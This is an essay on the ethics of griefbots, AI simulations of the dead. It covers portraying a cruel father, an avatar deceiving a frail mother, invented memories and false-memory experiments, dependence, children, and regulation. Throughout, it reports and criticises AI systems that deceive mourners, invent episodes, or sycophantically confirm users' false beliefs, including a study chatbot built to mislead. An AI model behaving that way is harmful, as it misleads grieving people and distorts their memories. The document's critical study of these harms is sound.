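Suppose Joan wants a griefbot of her father, Walter, so that she can finally answer him back. She has good reasons to want it to be as cruel as he was. A gentle version would contradict what she remembers, and relatives who always told her she exaggerated could use it as evidence. She would also find it hard to stay angry with a kind old man who seemed puzzled by her accusations. If the provider removes the cruelty without asking her, it decides for the family what sort of man he was.

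The main reason not to reproduce a person's cruelty in a griefbot is that it would generate new insults. Joan already remembers her father's insults. A cruel griefbot would add others about her divorce or her grey hair, which he didn't live to see. These would hurt her even if they were exactly what he would have said, and if they weren't, they would also slander him. Some therapists have clients speak to an empty chair as though the person were sitting in it, but the client decides whether there is a reply.

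A provider might also find it hard to make a griefbot cruel in the way the person was. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models play 800 fictional characters and used another model to score how well they stayed in character. The average score was 3.21 for moral heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for selfish characters and 2.62 for villains. The models did especially badly with traits such as "manipulative", "deceitful" and "cruel", and often replaced subtle malice with open aggression. Walter rarely shouted, but he used to ask Joan, in front of guests, to repeat whatever she had just got wrong. A griefbot that shouted at her would be unpleasant, but it wouldn't be much like him.

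The case for truth rules out a falsely kind Walter, but a griefbot can describe his cruelty without performing it. In third-person mode it could tell Joan, "He often embarrassed you in front of guests. He admitted it in a letter to his brother, but there is no record that he ever apologised to you." That would support her memory without insulting her again. One participant in Manning and colleagues' study had a grandmother who talked at people and never had a real conversation with them. The participant thought the third-person version was more like her grandmother because it also delivered monologues. The researchers hadn't known about this habit, so the resemblance was accidental. The participant found it more recognisable than comforting.

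Describing the cruelty is therefore the better default, although it wouldn't give Joan someone to confront, and she might still start calling the narrator "Dad". A harsher first-person version could be defensible for a limited time if she understood what she was asking for and wanted to rehearse a confrontation, perhaps with a therapist present. It would not be defensible for a child, or for anyone who hadn't asked for it. Milder faults need less caution. Walter's curt messages and his refusal to admit he was lost would hurt nobody, and without them the bot would sound like any other chatbot.

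Joan may want an apology more than an argument. A first-person griefbot would probably give her one if she asked, since most people would prefer that reply. But Walter never apologised to her, so the griefbot would be making up what she most wanted from him. It should tell her that he left no apology, and show her the letter to his brother.

Tom can have a griefbot that is as patient with him as Walter was, because that portrayal is accurate too. It would mislead Tom only if he asked what Walter was like as a father and it described what Walter was like as a grandfather.

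## Do comforting inventions deceive mourners or change their memories?

In an invented example, an electrician named Peter dies of a heart attack at 58. His son, Luke, makes a griefbot of him with a cloned voice, and three people talk to it. Peter's mother, Edith, is 86 and frail. Nobody has told her that he died, and she thinks he is phoning from a job abroad. His widow, Clare, knows what the griefbot is and says goodnight to it because she likes to hear his voice say it back. Luke also knows what it is. When he asks it why Peter fell out with his brother, Ray, it replies, "I rang him three Christmases running. He never picked up." No record mentions any calls, but Luke believes it and doesn't invite Ray to his wedding.

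Edith is wrong about who is speaking to her, while Clare isn't wrong about anything. Luke knows he is talking to an AI, but he may be wrong about his father. A notice that read "You are talking to an AI" would correct Edith's mistake, but not any mistake Luke has made about his father.

Deceiving people normally means giving them a false belief on purpose. By that standard, the family deceives Edith, but nobody set out to make Luke believe in the Christmas calls, since the model only generated a likely answer. Still, a provider that knows its product makes up episodes, and sells it as a way to hear a father's stories, can't call the result an honest mistake, even if it doesn't know which episodes are made up.

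### Lying to a mother about her son

A case like Edith's has reportedly happened. Super Brain, a Chinese company that makes avatars of the dead, provided one of a man whose elderly mother didn't know he had died. She spoke to it believing it was her son. The company's founder has defended "well-intentioned lies" of this kind.

The defence has some force. The news might seriously harm a frail woman, and she may be able to do little with it except suffer. Families in many countries keep bad news from elderly relatives, and few people think them wicked for it. If the calls cheer her up and she never finds out, insisting on the truth can seem cruel.

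But good intentions don't show that she would want to be lied to. The lie keeps her from the funeral and from the company of others who are mourning her son. She may also act on it, by putting money aside for him or staying at home in case he visits. Keeping quiet about the death would do some of this harm too. The avatar adds to it, because whenever she begins to wonder, it gives her new evidence, in his face and voice, that he is alive. It also has to keep explaining why he never comes, and she could die believing that he couldn't be bothered to see her.

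The people who judge that she couldn't bear the truth also benefit from the lie. Her relatives avoid a conversation they dread, and the company gets paid. They may still be right about her health, but someone without those interests, such as her doctor, should have a say.

The mother's own earlier views matter most. If she once told her children never to let her know if one of them died before her, she agreed to their silence, and perhaps to active deception. Lying to her is also much easier to defend if she has severe dementia and forgets the death each time she hears of it, because she would relive the first shock without getting any further in her grief. Even then, a carer could often ask her to talk about her son instead of using an avatar. When the mother has a clear mind and never asked for such protection, the objections seem stronger than the founder's defence.

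### Clare's make-believe

Clare's use is easier to defend. Krueger and Osler argue that users of griefbots know they are engaging in make-believe. A child who feeds soup to a doll doesn't think the doll is hungry, and people who cry at a play feel real sadness without believing that anyone has died on stage. Clare can likewise find it soothing to hear "goodnight" without thinking that Peter said it.

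Some users describe their conversations this way. One woman interviewed for *Remember You* felt guilty for having thought, while her grandmother was suffering, that death might be better for her. After she talked to the griefbot about it, she felt better. "It felt like she was forgiving me. I know it is not real," she said. When the same griefbot said it wanted to hug her, it immediately added that it could only do so "in emptiness" and apologised, which moved her deeply. At least for her, a reminder that her grandmother wasn't there didn't spoil the comfort.

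Not everyone can be sure they will keep treating the simulation as a pretence. Another user, who simulated a friend, was "afraid of truly treating it as my friend" and then being hurt on discovering that it was just an AI. He knew it was an AI, but worried that his feelings would no longer reflect that.

The make-believe defence is also narrower than it seems, because make-believe protects people only from errors about things they know to be pretend, and a griefbot doesn't mark which of its statements are invented. People who watch a film about a medieval king know that the actor isn't the king, but they can still come to believe in a murder that the screenwriter made up. Luke likewise pretends that his father is speaking but takes the griefbot's stories as fact. Even Clare might do this if Peter's griefbot mentioned one evening that he had been planning a trip for their anniversary.

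### How an invention becomes a memory

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the fullest account of Luke's problem in "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion" (*Philosophy & Technology*, 3 November 2026). SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes the paper in detail. Ward uses "mnemonic distortion" to name a harm to what people know. A griefbot misrepresents the dead person, and the misrepresentation enters a mourner's memory and then shapes the mourner's idea of who that person was.

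The argument begins with a problem Ward calls "boundary conflation". Quotations, reasonable guesses and inventions all reach the user through the same interface and in the same voice, as the earlier example of Alun's griefbot showed.

The statements that the user recognises also make the others more believable. Ward compares this to reading an apparently factual biography of an author you already know a lot about. Much of it matches what you know, so you accept the parts that are new to you, and your picture of the author changes. If the biographer made up some of those new parts and nothing on the page shows which, you can't remove them from that picture.

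Some invented figures show why this mistake is easy to make. Suppose Luke checks 40 of the griefbot's statements against his own memory and finds 38 correct. He might reasonably conclude that it is right about 95 per cent of the time. But Luke supplied the archive, so the statements he can check are mostly ones that it covers. Among statements that nothing in the archive supports, such as the one about the Christmas calls, perhaps one in five is true. Luke learned almost nothing from his careful test about these statements, which he most needed to check.

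In the last step, the mixture enters the mourner's memory. Ward thinks three things make this more likely. People tend to overestimate how accurate language models are. They also tend to think a source is more capable when it responds to them, which Ward calls a presence bias. Finally, grief can impair thinking.

Ward argues that users get information from the chatbot even if many of them want only to feel close to the dead person. Someone who asks a simulated father about the day's news, just to hear him grumble, comes away with a belief about what he would have thought. A photograph of him contains no new claims, so it doesn't carry this risk.

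Altered photographs can give people false memories. In an experiment described in the Deccan Herald, 200 volunteers looked at 24 images, some from news sites and some personal, such as wedding photos. A few minutes later, one group saw the same images again, while three other groups saw versions that AI had edited, animated, or both edited and animated. The first group made a few mistakes about the originals, but the other three reported significantly more false memories. A service that makes a dead man smile and wave in an old wedding photo may therefore lead his family to remember movements that the original never showed.

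### Ward's concession, and what it leaves

Ward accepts that memory was never a faithful recording, since everyone reconstructs the past when recalling it. Imagining how a dead parent would have reacted to something can change how we remember them, and so can hearing a sister's version of an old quarrel. Ward claims only that griefbots carry a distinctive risk, because they supply new material that users didn't create and can't easily check.

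This doesn't yet distinguish griefbots from sisters. Luke's aunt could also tell him about the Christmas calls, and he wouldn't have made up her story or be able to check it. She could be lying, or confused about the year. But she was alive at the time and had some chance of knowing. Luke can ask her how she found out, and he can allow for the fact that she never liked Ray. Most importantly, she speaks as herself, so he hears her account as her opinion of the quarrel. The griefbot wasn't there and couldn't have found out what happened, yet it gives its version as Peter's own testimony. It is more like a spirit medium, who also speaks for the dead without any access to them. Many people who would never trust a medium will probably trust a griefbot, because so much of what it tells them does come from the dead person's messages.

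Ward also says that the risk is "contingent on design" and that griefbots won't always distort memory, which seems right. A griefbot that replies only with exact quotations couldn't have told Luke about phone calls that no record mentions. Labels that show where each statement comes from would address boundary conflation directly. But a language model told to speak as Peter will produce this conflation unless somebody takes steps to prevent it, and those steps make the voice less like Peter's.

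### What users in China noticed

*Remember You* is the most detailed account so far of what long-term users think is happening to their memories. For the paper, Yifan Li and Xingyu Lan of Fudan University interviewed 26 people they found on Chinese social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning. All had talked to a griefbot for at least a month, and two for two years. Twenty were women, nobody was older than 40, and half had simulated a grandparent. Most used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, so they had written the description of the dead person themselves.

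Users took an active part in the simulations. One woman wrote out a timeline of how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love. A man supplied his friend's pet phrases. Some put a lot of time and technical effort into preparing recordings for a voice clone. When replies sounded wrong, users usually corrected the griefbot or changed the subject, and kept going.

Li and Lan describe three changes in memory. The first is reinforcement. Whatever users enter about the dead person comes back to them in conversation, often many times, which strengthens those memories. A 19-year-old said that her memories of her grandmother had been vague when she tried to recall them alone, and that talking to the griefbot had "deepened" them. But if a granddaughter enters ten happy afternoons and leaves out the arguments, the griefbot will bring up only the afternoons. Ward's definition is about misrepresentations,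 but a griefbot could be accurate in everything it says and still skew what someone remembers.

The second change is idealisation. A woman of 40 expected her memories of her father's stubborn and stern side to fade over time, and she welcomed this because she didn't want him "to become like that". She was idealising him herself, as mourners did long before griefbots, for example in eulogies. A griefbot may add a simulated father who confirms the idealised version every evening. We can't tell from her account whether that speeds up the forgetting, because she can't say how she would have remembered him without the griefbot.

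The third change is that old memories blur with new ones. The best example is the woman, mentioned earlier, whose griefbot described the windy day. It told her, "It was very windy that day. I told you to wear your scarf," and claimed that she had wrapped the scarf around her grandmother's neck instead. She had carefully kept anything shameful about her family out of the griefbot, but that gave her no control over what it said. If the photograph she had shown it included a scarf, the model could have built the story around that detail, and the photograph would then have seemed to support the story.

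Strictly speaking, she hadn't formed a false memory, because she still doubted the story when she spoke to the interviewers. But she might no longer doubt it a year later, if she could still picture the scarf clearly and had forgotten where the picture came from.

The griefbot's mistakes sometimes protected users. An illogical answer, or one that contradicted their memories, could jolt them out of the conversation and remind them that they were talking to a chatbot. If so, a griefbot that makes fewer obvious mistakes will produce fewer inventions, but it will also give users fewer reasons to doubt the ones that remain. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

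These interviews show that such changes can seem to happen and what they feel like, but not how often memory changes. Li and Lan asked people whether the griefbot had "subtly influenced" their memories, but someone whose memory has changed without their noticing will answer no. Nobody had recorded what the interviewees remembered before they started, and there was no comparison group of mourners without griefbots, whose memories will also have faded and improved. The study excluded anyone who gave up within a month, and Li and Lan suspect that recruiting online attracted people who were already comfortable with new technology, so even if all 26 interviewees had reported a blurred memory, that wouldn't provide a rate for users in general.

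### Experiments with planted errors

Misleading information can change how people remember an event, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. They can measure it by controlling what people see first and what they hear about it afterwards. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer did this in 1974 with films of car accidents. A week after watching, people were more likely to report broken glass, which the film didn't show, if the researchers had earlier asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other. In 1978, Loftus and two colleagues showed 1,242 participants slides of an accident and misled some of them about a road sign. As SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) recounts, false information distorted memory more when participants received it just before the test than straight after the slides, presumably because the original memory had faded by then.

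Chatbots can produce false memories too. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) tested 200 people on a video of a robbery. Some answered a questionnaire with misleading questions, some discussed the robbery with a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and others discussed it with a chatbot that generated its own replies. A control group was asked no misleading questions.

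| How people met the misleading questions | Responses that were false memories |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 21.6% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% |

The figure for the generative chatbot was nearly three times that of the control group, and it was still 36.8 per cent a week later. The chatbot told people their wrong answers were correct and kept up the false suggestion when they said they were unsure. The researchers had set it up to mislead, which presumably no griefbot provider does. But a griefbot that tends to agree with its user could confirm errors in much the same way.

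A 2025 experiment used smaller errors. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that an AI that slipped misinformation into a conversation increased people's false memories and reduced their memory of correct information. The 180 participants first read an article. They then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, or did neither. The misleading summary raised the number of false memories, and the misleading chatbot raised it further. Both the errors and the conversational format therefore contributed to the false memories, and griefbots deliver everything in conversation.

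*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) reports another experiment with road signs. Participants watched an animation in which a red car approached either a stop sign or a yield sign and then hit a pedestrian. A day or two later, they read an AI-generated summary and took a test with two choices for each question. Among the 328 participants, those whose summary had the right sign chose correctly 83.6 per cent of the time, compared with 44.8 per cent for those whose summary had the wrong one. Participants remembered at least some of the scene, since 96.6 per cent of answers about whether it was day or night were right.

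The gap is probably larger than the damage, because the accurate summary would have given the right answer to people who had forgotten the sign. Some misled participants may also have still remembered the stop sign but trusted the text more. The difference between trusting the text and having a changed memory might be important for a witness in court, but it matters less for a mourner, because someone who always defers to the griefbot's version will tell the family the same stories as someone whose memory has changed.

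The finding most relevant to griefbots is that participants accepted the error just as often when told that an AI had written the summary as when told that a person had. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) also reports that their trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference. Knowing that a machine produced a statement didn't protect people who had no way of knowing that it was false, which fits Luke's case.

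### From road signs to grandmothers

These experiments may exaggerate the danger to mourners in some ways. Participants watched a short clip once and had no reason to care about the sign. Clare was married to Peter for thirty years, so a griefbot is unlikely to persuade her that he was cheerful if he wasn't. Researchers also chose the errors and made sure participants encountered them, whereas nobody knows how many of a griefbot's statements about the past are false.

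But the inventions are likely to do more harm to Clare's memories of small, unrecorded events than to her general impression of Peter. They tend to be about such events, like a windy day or an unanswered phone call, which are much more similar to a road sign. Mourners may also hear an invention many times over several months, and they often want it to be true, whereas the participants had no reason to hope for a yield sign.

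Mourners also have to remember who first mentioned something, and people are bad at this when they have worked with an AI. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people could recall if they or an AI had come up with an idea, and who had then elaborated it. When they had worked without AI, they identified the source of an idea correctly 92.4 per cent of the time. When the AI supplied the idea and they elaborated it themselves, this fell to 37.7 per cent. They also overestimated their accuracy. The task had nothing to do with grief, but the pattern is worrying. If a griefbot mentions a scarf and the granddaughter adds that it must have been the red one from the market, the detail she added could later convince her that she remembers the scarf.

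The error can also start with the mourner. Osler, who defended griefbots as make-believe, warns in recent work described by ScienceBlog that chatbots in general can affirm a person's false beliefs and build on them. Suppose Luke already half suspected his uncle and had asked, "Ray never answered your calls, did he?" The griefbot would probably have agreed and added the three Christmases, and Luke would have heard his own suspicion repeated as his father's testimony.

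Luke has no memory of the calls, so he ends up with a false belief rather than a false memory. False beliefs may be the more common problem, because people often ask griefbots about things they never witnessed, such as a parent's childhood or a marriage before they were born, and have no memory that could contradict the answer. The experiments provide little evidence about this, since every participant had seen or read the original.

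Researchers could study whether griefbots change memories by using griefbots of living grandparents, since planting false stories in the minds of bereaved people would be cruel. Grandchildren would first record what they remembered about forty family events, some of which the researchers would keep out of the griefbot's archive. Half of the grandchildren would talk to the griefbot for six months, and then all of them would describe the events again. The grandparents could say which of the new details were wrong, as far as they remembered, and correct them in person afterwards.

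## Does talking to a griefbot help or harm grieving people?

Two philosophers invented the example of Stella to show how a griefbot might support a mourner. Every night, Stella talks to a griefbot of her grandmother, Jean. She tells it about her day, shares secrets and listens to Jean's voice, which she finds soothing. Lindemann (2022), in *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’*, uses the same example and worries that Stella is becoming dependent. Both sides agree that the conversations comfort her, but they disagree about how that comfort will affect her grief over the following months.

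### How the same conversation could help or harm

*Communing with the dead online*, by Krueger and Osler, describes the "habits of intimacy" that people develop when they share their lives. For example, someone comes home upset by a colleague's remark, their partner pours a glass of wine and asks about the day, and by the end of the story the remark seems less unkind. A death ends this way of making sense of things just when the survivor needs it most. A griefbot can bring part of it back by giving the mourner someone to tell, and by replying in a familiar tone that calms or encourages them. It also lets them say what they never got round to saying. Eugenia Kuyda read the messages people had sent to her bot of Roman Mazurenko and found that they were about love, or about things his friends had never had time to tell him.

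On this account, the conversations help the bond to change. Stella can tell the griefbot about her new job, but it has no life of its own to tell her about. Krueger and Osler call this "thin reciprocity". They think users feel what is missing, and that this nudges them to adjust to the death. If so, part of the benefit comes from the griefbot's limitations. A griefbot that messaged Stella each morning and described what "Jean" had been doing would hide the limitation that was supposed to help her.

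Lindemann has a different idea of what has to change. Mourners normally turn a bond between two people into an inner presence, a comforting sense of the person that they can't lose. They also stop being torn between a world that still has the person in it and one that doesn't. Lindemann fears that a griefbot delays both changes. Whenever Stella misses Jean badly, she can send a message and get a reply that sounds like Jean, so she never has to get through an evening without her. The bond stays partly outside Stella, in a company's software, and Lindemann calls it a "pseudo-bond". If the company closed, Stella would lose part of her connection to Jean again.

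Lindemann thinks old letters don't carry the same risk because they can't answer new questions. She also expects some users to start finding living people disappointing compared with a griefbot that is always available and patient. She acknowledges having no empirical evidence for any of this.

Other writers have tried to explain why griefbots might affect people differently. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) cites Regina Fabry and Mark Alfano, who describe griefbots as "affective scaffolds", things outside us that we use to shape our feelings, such as a playlist for calming down after work. A scaffold's effect depends on the person using it. A user interviewed for *Remember You* called her griefbot a crutch, and a crutch helps someone with a broken leg but can hold back someone whose leg has healed. This idea doesn't settle whether griefbots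 help or harm, though. *A pessimistic approach to griefbots* (2025) accepts that they are affective scaffolds but still reaches a pessimistic conclusion, because it starts from the "Freudian view" of successful grief, which is usually taken to mean letting go of the dead.

The dual-process model of grief, developed by Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut, may be a better guide to the differences. As Hatherley and colleagues explain it, healthy mourners alternate between facing the loss, by yearning for the person or going over what happened, and rebuilding their lives, by learning new skills or meeting new people. Getting stuck in either one raises the risk of prolonged grief disorder. Stella's griefbot could keep her stuck if she spends every evening telling it how much she misses Jean, but it could help her rebuild if "Jean" talks her through a job application.

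The two accounts make different predictions, but not about everything:

| What researchers could measure | If the griefbot helps the bond to change | If the griefbot stands in for the dead person |
|---|---|---|
| Distress in the first weeks | Falls | Falls |
| Time spent with other people | Stays the same or rises | Falls |
| Closeness to the dead person when the griefbot is switched off | Grows | Depends on being able to switch it on again |
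| Attempts to cut down | Succeed | Often fail |
| Grief after access ends | Stays lower | Returns, perhaps to its earlier level |

Most of the evidence so far comes from users who say that a griefbot comforted them. Both accounts predict early comfort, so these reports don't favour either one.

### What users have reported

No controlled trial has compared mourners who use a griefbot with mourners who don't. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that without such evidence, "strong claims in either direction are unwarranted".

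*The "Conversation" about Loss* (Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2023) is one of the first studies of people who used chatbots after a death. The researchers recruited ten mourners through Facebook, Reddit and chatbot forums and interviewed each for about an hour. Only five had talked to a simulation of the person they lost, according to Undark (2024). The others used chatbots in different roles, such as a friend. According to the summary in *Non-death loss and GenAI* (Manevich and Haber, 2026), participants said they felt safe expressing their feelings to the chatbots, and some felt more comfortable doing so than with a therapist or close relative. They saw the chatbots as a temporary addition to human relationships, not a substitute for them.

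This is what Krueger and Osler would expect, but it is weak support. The researchers advertised for people who were using chatbots to cope, so anyone who had tried one, felt worse and stopped was unlikely to take part. One sample question asked whether the chatbot had said anything that made the person feel better, which invites a favourable answer. Five people are also too few to reveal a harm that affects, say, one user in twenty.

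Newer studies are larger but have similar gaps. Most of the 26 users in *Remember You* reported emotional relief, and the 16 volunteers in Manning and colleagues' study were "largely positive" about their single session, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. ‘Ghost’ of a Deceased Loved One?* (2026). Neither study tracked people's grief over time.

Lu and colleagues also asked their interviewees in Guangdong what effects they expected griefbots to have. One teacher thought a griefbot could reduce the trauma of a sudden death, while another feared it would keep people "trapped in the past". The researchers didn't require participants to have used a griefbot, or even to have lost anyone. The interviews therefore show that the public shares the philosophers' hopes and fears, but they don't show which of those hopes and fears are correct.

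The nearest thing to longitudinal evidence appears to support Lindemann. Manevich and Haber describe a study by Kawashima and colleagues in which bereaved people's desire to keep a digital bond with the dead predicted more severe prolonged grief about five months later. But the study measured desire for a digital bond, not use of a griefbot, and the people who suffer most may also want a bond most. In *Prolonged grief symptoms and lingering attachment predict approach behavior toward the deceased*, Eisma, de Lang and colleagues (2025) studied how 72 bereaved adults looked at pictures of the person they had lost, and found that people with more severe symptoms were more drawn towards the dead person. If severe grief also draws people to griefbots, a survey could find that users have severe grief even if griefbots help them.

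### When the mourner supplies both voices

Grief therapists already ask patients to talk to the dead. In the empty chair exercise, a patient alternates between speaking to the dead person as though they were in the room and answering from that person's point of view. Hatherley and colleagues describe the psychologist Robert Neimeyer's session with Maria, a 45-year-old grieving a terminated pregnancy. Maria told her daughter that she would have wanted her to have two loving parents. She hesitated, then added that love should have been enough, "but I had my own needs". With Neimeyer's encouragement, she told her daughter that she had needed support and more commitment in her marriage.

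Trials of treatments that include imagined conversations with the dead are encouraging. In 2005, Katherine Shear and colleagues randomly assigned 95 people with complicated grief, an earlier name for much the same condition as prolonged grief disorder, to one of two therapies. The therapy that included an imagined conversation helped 51 per cent of patients, compared with 28 per cent for standard interpersonal psychotherapy. But that therapy also had patients retell the story of the death and work towards personal goals, so the trial doesn't show how much the conversation contributed. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a recent open trial of the empty chair exercise itself, but open trials often have no comparison group.

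Hatherley and colleagues suggest that therapists could use griefbots as an extension of what they already do. A patient would first write a letter to the dead person, then try the empty chair, and later talk to a griefbot under supervision, with the dead person seeming more present at each step. Alternatively, the patient could start with the griefbot soon after the death and gradually phase it out. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Transforming the Grieving Process*, one speaker similarly describes a griefbot as a more literal version of the imagined conversations that mourners have always had.

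That may be right about why people want griefbots, but griefbots may not work the way the empty-chair exercise does. Maria had to find her daughter's side of the conversation herself, which led her to something she hadn't said before. A griefbot would have given her an answer to read. If the exercise works because patients have to put the other person's view into words, a griefbot does the useful part for them. Hatherley and colleagues accept that this difference is fundamental and that only research can show whether it matters. A griefbot might help more than an empty chair if the patient needs to hear something unexpected.

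Unexpected replies can also do harm. Christi Angel, a practising Christian, was talking to a simulation of her dead partner, Cameroun, when it told her that he was "in hell", which she found highly distressing. A patient who feels strong guilt might imagine the same reply in an empty chair exercise, but a therapist would be there to help. Therapists also avoid these exercises with some patients, such as those with delusions or severe traumatic stress. Angel was using a consumer service, with no therapist to decide whether it was suitable for her.

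Mourners who post on a dead friend's Facebook page also get replies, but from each other. *He's Still There* (Akinyemi and Hassett, 2021) analysed such pages and interviewed bereaved users. Replies to posts about the dead person strengthened the sense of connection, and shared memories sometimes taught mourners new things about the person. A griefbot can answer Stella at any hour, but it can't tell her a true story about Jean that only Jean's old neighbour knows.

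Experiments with ordinary chatbots give some idea of what constant availability might do. In 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how much time to spend with the chatbot. Those who spent more time with it each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Loneliness may have led them to talk more, so the study doesn't show whether heavy use would make a lonely mourner lonelier.

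### When comfort becomes dependence

A user is dependent on a griefbot if they can't do without it and this makes their life worse. Using it every day is not enough. Lindemann's account covers the first condition, describing users who feel unable to manage their grief without the griefbot and who keep using it because they fear losing the dead person again. The second condition is there because needing something, such as glasses, is not always a problem.

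How often someone uses a griefbot doesn't by itself show whether they depend on it. Suppose two widowers each talk to a griefbot of their wife for twenty minutes before bed. One goes to stay with his daughter, forgets about the griefbot for a week and is glad to return to it. The other turns down his daughter's invitation because he doesn't want her to hear him talking to it. Their usage would look the same until the visit, but only the second man shows signs of dependence. Infrequent use can be a problem too. A woman might consult a griefbot of her father only once a month, but be unable to accept a job or end a relationship until it approves.

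Hatherley and colleagues give a clearer example in Eric, an invented man in his twenties who makes a griefbot of his mother. In one version, he finds the conversations comforting and returns to them regularly. In another, he uses the griefbot for several hours a day and eventually sees a therapist for help giving it up. The hours are a warning sign, but his need for help to stop is better evidence of harm.

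Standard signs of disordered grief don't neatly separate comfort from dependence. *The Sound of Grief*, which discusses recreations of dead people's voices, lists "excessive proximity seeking" as one possible sign, which includes being drawn to sights, sounds, smells or objects that make the dead person feel nearer. Almost anyone who talks to a griefbot wants to feel close to the dead person, so applying this sign to griefbot users requires deciding how much proximity seeking is excessive.

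Users could test themselves by planning a week without the griefbot. Feeling sad on the first evening would be weak evidence of dependence, since people also feel sad when they mislay a wedding ring. It would be more worrying if the distress didn't ease, or if the user wanted to get through the week but couldn't. Interviewees in *Remember You* were widely aware that they might come to rely too much on their griefbots, and some felt uneasy when a griefbot seemed to be replacing living people. That awareness is reassuring, but interviewees who had lost control of their use might not have noticed or admitted it.

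### Who may be at greater risk

Recently bereaved people have the most obvious reasons to want a griefbot, but they are perhaps also the most at risk of being harmed by one. Krueger and Osler describe how people in early grief keep searching for the person who died, scanning the room when they come home from work or reaching across the bed. Nobody is there, and over time they presumably learn to stop expecting anyone. A griefbot might interfere with this learning because it answers. But Lu and colleagues cite research suggesting that talking to an AI can be especially comforting soon after a death. A few weeks of such comfort might do no lasting harm.

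The intensity of someone's grief may be a better guide than the date of the death. In *Prolonged grief disorder in DSM-5-TR* (2021), Boelen and Lenferink note evidence that people with strong symptoms of prolonged grief in the first year are more likely to have lasting grief later. Manevich and Haber cite a meta-analysis that identified other risk factors, including depression, a violent or sudden death, anxious attachment, and the loss of a child or partner. The strongest was grief that began before the death, as it often does for people caring for a dying relative.

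These factors predict prolonged grief, not a bad reaction to griefbots, though the two plausibly overlap. Manevich and Haber point to research that compares prolonged grief disorder to addiction because of how it involves the brain's reward system. They suggest that a griefbot might activate the same mechanisms and strengthen an attachment that the person needs to loosen, but they say nobody has established this.

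It is harder to tell whether griefbots help or harm isolated people. Lu and colleagues suggest that griefbots could particularly help people with little other support, such as elderly people who live alone. But nobody will notice if a griefbot becomes the only company of a widow with no visitors, whereas Stella might have friends who notice if she starts cancelling plans.

Some users also find it hard to keep treating the griefbot as make-believe. Rebecca Nolan, whose father died when she was 14, was building a "Dadbot" of him when she learned that her mother was dying. Although she had been wary of the project from the start, part of her thought that if it worked, she wouldn't have to lose her mother as well. Krueger and Osler's defence assumes that users know they are pretending, and Nolan did know. Her case suggests that knowing this may not protect people when they most want the pretence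 to be true.

### A griefbot for an eight-year-old

Children may not have that knowledge to begin with. In a story by Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, a dying mother named Anna leaves her eight-year-old son, Sam, a griefbot that eventually describes meeting him in person.

Anna's plan has some merit. Sam will have fewer memories of her than an adult child would, and some of those will fade. A nurse whom Lu and colleagues interviewed thought a griefbot could support the emotional development of a child who only vaguely remembers a parent. Anna's griefbot could tell Sam how she chose his name or what frightened her when she was eight, and he might be grateful for that at 18.

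But the same lack of memories makes Lindemann's worry more serious. Stella can compare her griefbot with decades of memories of the real Jean. If Sam talks to his for ten years, he will have spent longer with it than he ever spent with Anna. The inner presence he carries into adult life might be kind and useful, but it could mostly reflect how a language model portrays a loving mother, rather than Anna herself.

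Sam also can't be expected to recognise how little the relationship is reciprocated. If the griefbot promised to meet him, an adult would know that the software had gone wrong, but an eight-year-old may believe the promise and pack a bag. If he concludes that his mother could come back and chooses not to, the griefbot will have given him a reason to feel abandoned as well as bereaved.

Manevich and Haber report that mental health clinicians also had significant reservations about giving AI tools to children who were expecting to lose a parent. The clinicians stressed the need for professional oversight and tools suited to the child's stage of development. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would restrict griefbots to adults. That restriction seems right for a griefbot that speaks as Anna and that Sam can use alone. It is less clear that it should rule out a collection of her recorded stories,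 which his father could play with him and discuss afterwards. The recordings would give Sam most of what Anna wanted for him without giving him the impression that she is still there.

### Should griefbots be medical devices?

Lindemann proposes that regulators consider classifying griefbots as medical devices for treating prolonged grief disorder. Providers would have to show in trials that their griefbots were safe and helped patients. Only people with the diagnosis could use one, under the supervision of a psychologist or psychiatrist. Conversations would count as patient data, which would prevent a griefbot from recommending products such as T-shirts based on what a patient had told it.

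The proposal would make companies produce the missing evidence. It would also let someone notice dependence and limit how often a patient uses the griefbot. It would have protected Sam, at least from a griefbot that nobody had tested on children.

The main weakness of Lindemann's proposal is that it reserves griefbots for the people they might harm most. She thinks griefbots could disrupt grief that would otherwise go well, but might help when grief has already gone badly. Her main evidence is a Korean mother who met a virtual-reality figure of her dead daughter and said afterwards that she felt she had finally been able to say goodbye. As Lindemann acknowledges, the meeting was scripted and happened only once. It is weak evidence about a griefbot that generates its own replies and is available every night. Unless supervision makes a large difference, such a griefbot may be especially unsuitable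 for someone who already can't stop searching for the dead.

The rule would also exclude nearly everyone else. Under the American criteria, an adult can't receive the diagnosis until twelve months after the death, so no adult could use a griefbot in the first year. Most mourners never develop the disorder, so they could never use one. A man who wants to hear his late wife's voice on their anniversary isn't ill, and it seems heavy-handed to make him prove an illness first.

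Regulating griefbots as medical devices would also be difficult to enforce. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish "explicit" services such as Project December, which advertise simulations of the dead, from "covert" ones such as Replika and Character.AI, which people use for the same purpose even though they aren't marketed for it. Doubao, which most of the *Remember You* interviewees used, is a general-purpose chatbot, and regulators could hardly classify it as a medical device just because some users ask it to imitate a dead relative. If they regulated only the explicit services, mourners could switch to products with no safeguards for grief.

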